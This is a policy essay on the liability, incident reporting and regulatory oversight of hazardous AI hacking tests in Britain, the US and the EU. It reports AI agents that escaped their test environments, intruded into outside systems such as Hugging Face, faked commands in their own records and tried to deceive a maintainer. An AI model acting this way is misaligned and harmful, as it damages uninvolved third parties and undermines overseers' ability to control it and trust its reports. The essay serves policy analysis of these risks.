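The American computer-crime statute lets victims sue too, but they must show that someone violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. The statute also excludes claims for negligently designed software. In California, a law known as AB 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue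 that the victim was partly at fault. Anthropic's models got into victims' systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so those victims could face that last argument.

### California's case against OpenAI

In the main public lawsuit so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

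Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, finds it encouraging that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. In the incidents at Irregular, a victim would first have to find out what each of the two companies had done.

Even if California wins, the case may do little for Hugging Face. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would go to public funds. If the court counted each of the 80 reported cases as one violation, each defendant would pay at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the ordered changes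 would probably matter more than the penalties.

### What contracts can do for an outsider

Developers and testers can agree who pays if a test causes harm. Suppose an agent escapes from the Heron 4 test through a connection that Calder left open, and costs a stranger £400,000. Calder's contract with Fenwright caps Calder's liability at £100,000. The stranger never signed that contract, so the cap does not reduce the stranger's claim. If a court holds both companies liable for the whole loss, the stranger can collect £400,000 from Fenwright, which can then recover only £100,000 from Calder.

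The contract still affects the stranger indirectly. If it puts the whole cost on a small host with no insurance, the host may be less able to pay a claim. A developer can prevent this by requiring every tester and host to carry enough insurance.

Some outsiders also have contracts with a tester. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and anyone who opens a GitHub account accepts GitHub's terms, which AISI's agents broke. The terms of these contracts might support or limit a claim.

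Under English law, outsiders can also enforce a contract term meant to benefit them if the contract identifies them by name or description. Fenwright, Pellow and Calder could promise to pay the reasonable costs of "anyone whose systems the agent enters". An outsider could then claim those costs without proving negligence.

There is a good argument for such a promise. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer quoted by the Los Angeles Times, compared a developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. Under the law, a tiger's keeper generally has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. A hacking test with the filters off is similar in that the tester knows the system is dangerous, chooses to use it, and controls how it is contained. But the public benefits from capability tests, and unlimited liability could drive out small testers. A promise that covers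 investigation, repair and lost data, up to an insured limit, would meet most of that objection. The organisation that commissions the test should make the promise, because it decides whether the test happens.

### Blame-free reporting

The argument for blame-free reporting is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment, and hidden mistakes recur. The events of July support this. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed anything, so the company could probably have kept quiet, but it went public, and Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents.

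Heavy penalties could end such openness. California's complaint relies partly on cases that OpenAI itself reported, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to search less thoroughly or write less down. It isn't clear how much OpenAI volunteered, since the attorney general subpoenaed it in October.

The counterargument is that an institution can use openness to avoid consequences. It publishes a frank account and promises improvements, then everyone moves on and the victim pays for its own repairs. OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by saying its response had been extensive and transparent. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences in Australia for the Medicare breach. Voluntary reporting also lets companies choose when to disclose, and their promptness has varied. Google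 disclosed in September what its model had done in May.

Much of this conflict disappears once it is clear who is free from blame, and for what. An engineer who reports a mistake needs protection from being sacked. A company does not need the same protection from paying for the damage, because compensation repairs a loss and need not imply guilt. Protection from penalties is an intermediate case. Australia plans to give companies some if they report in time, which is sensible as long as staying silent would leave them much worse off.

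American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots who unintentionally break the rules can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence if they report the breach within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. The regulator can still find that they broke the rules, and the scheme does not protect them if they committed a crime or caused an accident. Under a similar rule for AI tests, Anthropic would have earned some leniency for its three-day notice, but OpenAI would not, because it stayed silent for 30 days after it found the Medicare breach.

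## What public authorities can require and who oversees them

A rule that rewards prompt reporting, like the one for American pilots, needs an authority that can demand the report. Few authorities can demand reports on AI tests. As of early December 2026, no law in Britain, the United States or the European Union (EU) requires a developer to get official approval before running a hacking test with the filters off. Of the three, the EU can demand the most from developers after something goes wrong. Britain has the best-funded government tester but gives it no legal powers over developers.

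| Question | Britain | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an authority approve a hazardous test? | No | No | No |
| Must developers report incidents in tests? | No general duty | In California, only the gravest; New York's duty starts in January 2027 | Yes, if the incident is serious and the law covers the model |
| Can an authority inspect or stop a test? | Not without the company's consent or a court order | Not without the company's consent or a court order | It can demand access to a model on the market; its power over internal tests is doubtful |
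| Who checks the authority when it is the tester? | Ministers, Parliament and the National Audit Office | Congress, its Government Accountability Office and an inspector general | The European Parliament, the Court of Auditors and the EU's courts |

### Why AISI cannot compel anyone

AISI is part of a government department. No act of Parliament created it or gave it powers, so it has to rely on voluntary agreements.

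According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government announced on 22 July that it was breaking up the science and technology department and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's agents began acting outside their test on Saturday 25 July. The announcement gave no date for the transfer, so it is unclear which department was responsible for AISI that weekend.

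AISI does not license models either. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee in October that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models (Infobae, *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule*, 2026). He accepted that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even if the institute thought it dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

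That had already caused an argument in the House of Lords. In June, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The release was not necessarily wrong. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested (The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*), so a rule against releasing any model with a known gap would have kept them all off the market. But only Anthropic had the power to decide whether the gaps in its models were tolerable.

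The companies say they would listen to a warning. At the October hearing, OpenAI's representative said the company could halt the training or release of a model it controlled, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if a British agency produced convincing evidence of danger (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). Both pointed out that their companies cannot always switch off a model running on another company's computers. Under these promises, each company decides for itself what evidence is convincing.

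According to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. By mid-October it had made none. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced a bill.

British law also imposes no general duty to report an incident in an AI test. Data protection law comes closest, because an organisation must usually tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours if a breach of personal data puts people at risk. That duty falls on whoever is responsible for the data, which in these incidents would normally be the organisation that was hacked. The Commissioner's office said in August that it was monitoring the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IT Pro's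 *Reports*.

In October, the government said it was looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of its work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the plan had no timetable and put no obligation on developers. She feared that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. That would have the same weakness as the data protection rule, since Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions and so could not have reported them.

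### How ministers and Parliament supervised AISI

When AISI is the tester, it authorises its own tests. The people who can question it afterwards are ministers, members of Parliament and auditors.

The day after AISI disclosed what its agents had done in July, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended the institute. "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly," he told The Indian Express. That is accurate for the hour after the security alert, but not for the three days before it. Narayan said the institute existed to find and share new behaviour of this kind. AISI answers to him, but he also presents it as one of Britain's strengths, which gives him little reason to dwell on its mistakes.

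Until the end of September, the prime minister's adviser on AI, Jade Leung, was also AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Combining the posts made sense in a field with few experts, but it meant that the prime minister's own adviser could not give him an outsider's view of AISI's test. She then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so some of the overlap remains.

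Parliament is further removed, but it focused on the companies. On 4 September, a month after AISI's disclosure, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask what OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face meant for British policy, what reporting rules existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contained no questions about AISI's own test.

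A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further. It sent ten questions to each of four developers, then questioned them, AISI and senior officials on 13 October. The session opened an inquiry that the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) calls long-term. The committee's formal role is to examine the business department, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which a different committee normally covers. Narayan has a post in both departments, which helps, but no single committee is clearly responsible for following AISI's tests from year to year.

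Select committees can call witnesses and publish what they find, but they cannot order a minister to change anything. By convention, the government replies to their reports within two months.

The National Audit Office is mainly concerned with money. It checks departments' accounts and can study whether a programme gives good value. AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the senior official in its department must answer to Parliament for how the institute spends it. An audit could establish whether AISI had a working process for accepting risk, but it would be a poor way to discover that a test network is open. No public audit of the July test seems to exist.

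All of these bodies can question AISI, but none of them routinely inspects its test environments.

### The access dispute of September 2026

Two episodes in September showed that AISI depends on consent. Early in the month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who replied in general terms about AI's risks and benefits (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

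Politico then reported that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from AISI until American reviews were finished. This request was more serious because it came from a government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and followed the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, unless the American review of that model had already finished.

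The White House dropped the request in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the news to the Telegraph, which broke the story. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited King Charles's summit with technology executives. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned against assuming that access to another country's technology would be permanent.

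A legal right to see models would have been of limited help in September. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a company a reason to refuse an informal request from the American government. But if that government turned the request into an order, the company would have to choose between the two countries, and Britain is the smaller market. The power would be more useful against a company that preferred not to cooperate.

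### Voluntary tests in the United States

The American government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute that wrote the guide for penetration testers. It was to receive about $10 million in 2026, a small fraction of AISI's budget. Developers give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements.

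The White House has added a framework for assessing the hacking abilities of the most powerful models. It discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The White House asks developers to submit these models 30 days before release, according to Semafor. Safety advocates criticise the secrecy. Semafor's columnist thinks their concern is misplaced, because the science is too young for any test to certify a model as safe, and the framework's real use is to give the government time to prepare for what is coming.

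Attackers could use the results of a hacking test, so there is good reason to keep them secret, but the procedure can be published. The ECB and the Bank of England publish their rules for simulated attacks on banks, including who approves the plan and who can halt the test, and keep the findings confidential. Without published rules for AI tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the American framework covers how to contain a dangerous test.

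The Trump administration has also announced voluntary standards under which companies promise strong internal controls. Adjei, a cybersecurity specialist, notes in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters* that the companies will appoint their own auditors and that their own boards will review the findings. The agreement, described as "morally binding", sets out no consequences for a company that fails to meet the standards.

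Incident reporting may become stricter. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and the Business Times report mentions no law that requires such reporting. In September, OpenAI said it would propose a way to report these incidents to the federal government.

Washington still has influence. Earlier in 2026, the administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit. The government has been willing to decide who may use a model but has left testing methods to developers. In September, it used its influence to delay tests by an allied government, but this did not make the tests inside American companies safer.

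CAISI also runs tests, so its own work needs oversight. Congress can question its leaders and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, and the Commerce Department has an inspector general. Like their British counterparts, these bodies mostly review work after it is done. NIST, CAISI's parent organisation, also helped write the voluntary practices for AI tests published in October, so it is advising others on a hazard that CAISI itself has to manage.

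### What California and New York require

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

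- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

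A risk is "catastrophic" if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing public suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion. The fourth category fits better, since some of OpenAI's agents faked commands in their own records. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

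SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a developer's framework required a named executive to approve any hacking test before it ran with the filters off, California could penalise the developer for running one without that approval. At present, the frameworks mostly leave such approvals out, so California has little to enforce in this area.

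New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision came closest to giving the state the power to stop a release.

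In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws such as these two.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

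Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act requires developers to run dangerous tests without requiring anyone to approve them.

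Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

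The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that had come into force six days earlier, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not postpone those in Article 55.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code is more specific about reporting than the Act is, and its deadline for reporting hacking is shorter than California's.

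| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving its model | 5 days after it learns of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
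| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's new oversight office |

If the code covered the model involved in the Medicare breach, and the breach was serious enough, OpenAI's report would have been due by 16 August, more than three weeks before the company told Australia. But the report would have gone to the EU, and nothing in the three deadlines would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. A reporting rule meant to protect outsiders also needs to require companies to tell the person whose system the agent entered.

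The Act's reach over a developer's internal work is also uncertain. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but under the code of practice, signatories should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A test of a model already on sale in Europe would be easier to bring under the Act than a test of an internal prototype. The Commission could probably examine GPT-5.6 Sol, but might have no right to examine the prototype that led the attack.

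### Why the EU's approval rule does not apply

Article 60 of the AI Act requires a company that wants to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions to submit a plan to a national authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can usually treat the plan as approved. The trial can last up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the company is liable for damage the trial causes.

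This applies to different experiments from hazardous capability tests, although it closely resembles the authorisation those tests need. High-risk systems are products with particular uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in this sense merely because it can hack. A real-world trial must also test a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A hacking test usually takes place in a simulation and measures something the developer does not want customers to do.

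As a result, an employer may need official approval to try out software for ranking applicants on real people, but nobody needs approval to order a model with its filters off to break into a simulated company. The difference made sense when legislators could assume that simulations were isolated from real systems. AISI's July test is the hardest case to classify, because its targets were simulated but its internet connection was real. Article 60 would not have covered AISI in any case, since Britain is outside the EU.

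Extending Article 60 to every capability test would be a mistake. A 30-day wait could delay urgent results, and automatic approval when the authority doesn't reply is a poor safeguard for an experiment that can harm strangers. Article 60's conditions would be more useful than its timetable. Inspectors could have tested the connection at Irregular, and a rule making the company liable would have settled who should pay.

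### British proposals to give AISI or a new regulator legal powers

The most detailed British proposal is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including model access, incident reporting, containment, the power to stop and redress for victims. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing and prohibit a release. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

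Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a single independent oversight body with powers to impose sanctions, as IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. Neither committee would give those powers to AISI, but the campaign group ControlAI would, by turning AISI into an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI independent of ministers but keeping it as a technical body, rather than a regulator, that advances the science of testing and supports outside assessors.

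In its public work, AISI has offered to help developers agree on shared technical practices but has not asked for powers to impose them. Engineers can revise such practices far sooner than Parliament can amend a statute. This is also the only approach available to AISI without new legislation, and civil servants do not usually campaign for laws that ministers have not proposed. AISI's silence on mandates is therefore weak evidence that its staff oppose them. Mint's columnist writes that many AISI staff privately want more government intervention.

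The least careful tester can ignore shared practice. Testers already knew in July that a sealed network was safer than an open one, but they lacked a reason to check the network on a busy day.

The developers disagree among themselves. At the October hearing, Anthropic's representative said the rules should be mandatory, and OpenAI's said it wanted at least some compulsory elements, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind's representative said the company's priority was to work on standards, and Meta's praised Britain's existing industry-specific regulators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said he had wanted to expose these differences.

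### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

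An evaluator inside OpenAI could have changed the outcome on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue, but only if the evaluator had seen the alert and been able to take it to someone with the power to stop the run. It is unclear whether a power to block training would have covered ExploitGym, because it was a test. Such a power might have covered the training in May, when agents first reached the internet. The British committee's proposal is better on this point because it would explicitly allow a regulator to pause testing.

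David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The phrase describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by making life hard for smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions of dollars can pay for independent testing much more easily than a small competitor can. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes the same point about OpenAI, which also wants compulsory rules.

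Legislators can deal with part of this by limiting the rules to the largest companies. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold, and OpenAI says national rules should concentrate on the biggest developers. That protects start-ups, but not a large rival that has fallen behind and needs to release models quickly to catch up. A company's support for a rule is also weak evidence for or against the rule, so Amodei could be right about testing even if Anthropic would profit from the law.

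Capture can also take a subtler form when each developer picks its own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, as the reviewers of the OpenAI incident admitted. A law could let the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. The voluntary American standards let the company choose its auditor, so relying on them instead of legislation doesn't protect against capture either. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who would write and apply the rules in Amodei's plan, but it doesn't show that the companies should keep doing both themselves.

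### Should a body that runs dangerous tests also set the rules?

Most of the British proposals assign testing and regulation to separate bodies. The argument is that a regulator that also ran hazardous tests would have an interest in the rules for them, tend to regard its own habits as reasonable, and have to investigate itself after an accident.

AISI's history supports this to some extent. If the institute had written binding rules in June, they would probably have allowed the set-up that failed a few weeks later, because AISI regarded it as common practice. This would not have required bad faith, since people rarely forbid a routine practice that hasn't caused them problems.

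The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of criticism that promoting the industry weakened safety regulation. AISI does not promote AI in the same way, but its reputation depends on testing new models quickly, and strict rules would slow that testing.

A serious practical argument against separating the regulator from AISI is that few people know how to contain a capable agent, and many of those in British public service work at AISI. A regulator without that experience might write rules that are easy to check but miss the danger, such as a requirement for longer risk assessments. After its own test failed, AISI understood better than almost anyone what live monitoring has to catch. A separate regulator would also depend on AISI for evidence, so it would not be fully independent.

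A single body with legal powers would not need to stay on good terms with developers to get access, but it might learn less from them. Companies speak more freely to a tester that cannot fine them, and AISI gets much of its information through such conversations.

Banking supervisors have found a workable way to divide these roles. Under TIBER-EU, the people who approve an attack plan know the work well, but they neither carry out the attack nor answer for the result. The EU has been less careful to separate roles in AI testing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a dangerous model itself, on a network that it or its contractors have set up, while also enforcing the rules for developers. The Act places duties on developers but includes little about how the Commission should contain a model during its own evaluation.

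Testers should have some part in making the rules. AISI should draft the technical standards, because nobody else in government can do it as well, but it should not have the final say on them or decide whether its own tests meet them. Someone outside AISI must be able to enter its premises, check the network and stop a run.

The British committee's plan could provide this, but only if the new regulator has power over AISI as well as over companies. A British statute binds the government only if its wording states or clearly implies that it does, so a law written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind could fail to cover the public body that ran the July test.

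Workplace safety law shows one way to close that gap. It binds government departments, although the Health and Safety Executive cannot prosecute them. If the executive thinks a department would otherwise have faced prosecution, it can hold a hearing and issue a "Crown censure", a formal record of the failing. Such a procedure would have let someone outside AISI decide whether the institute's precautions had been good enough, though it would not have paid the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive.
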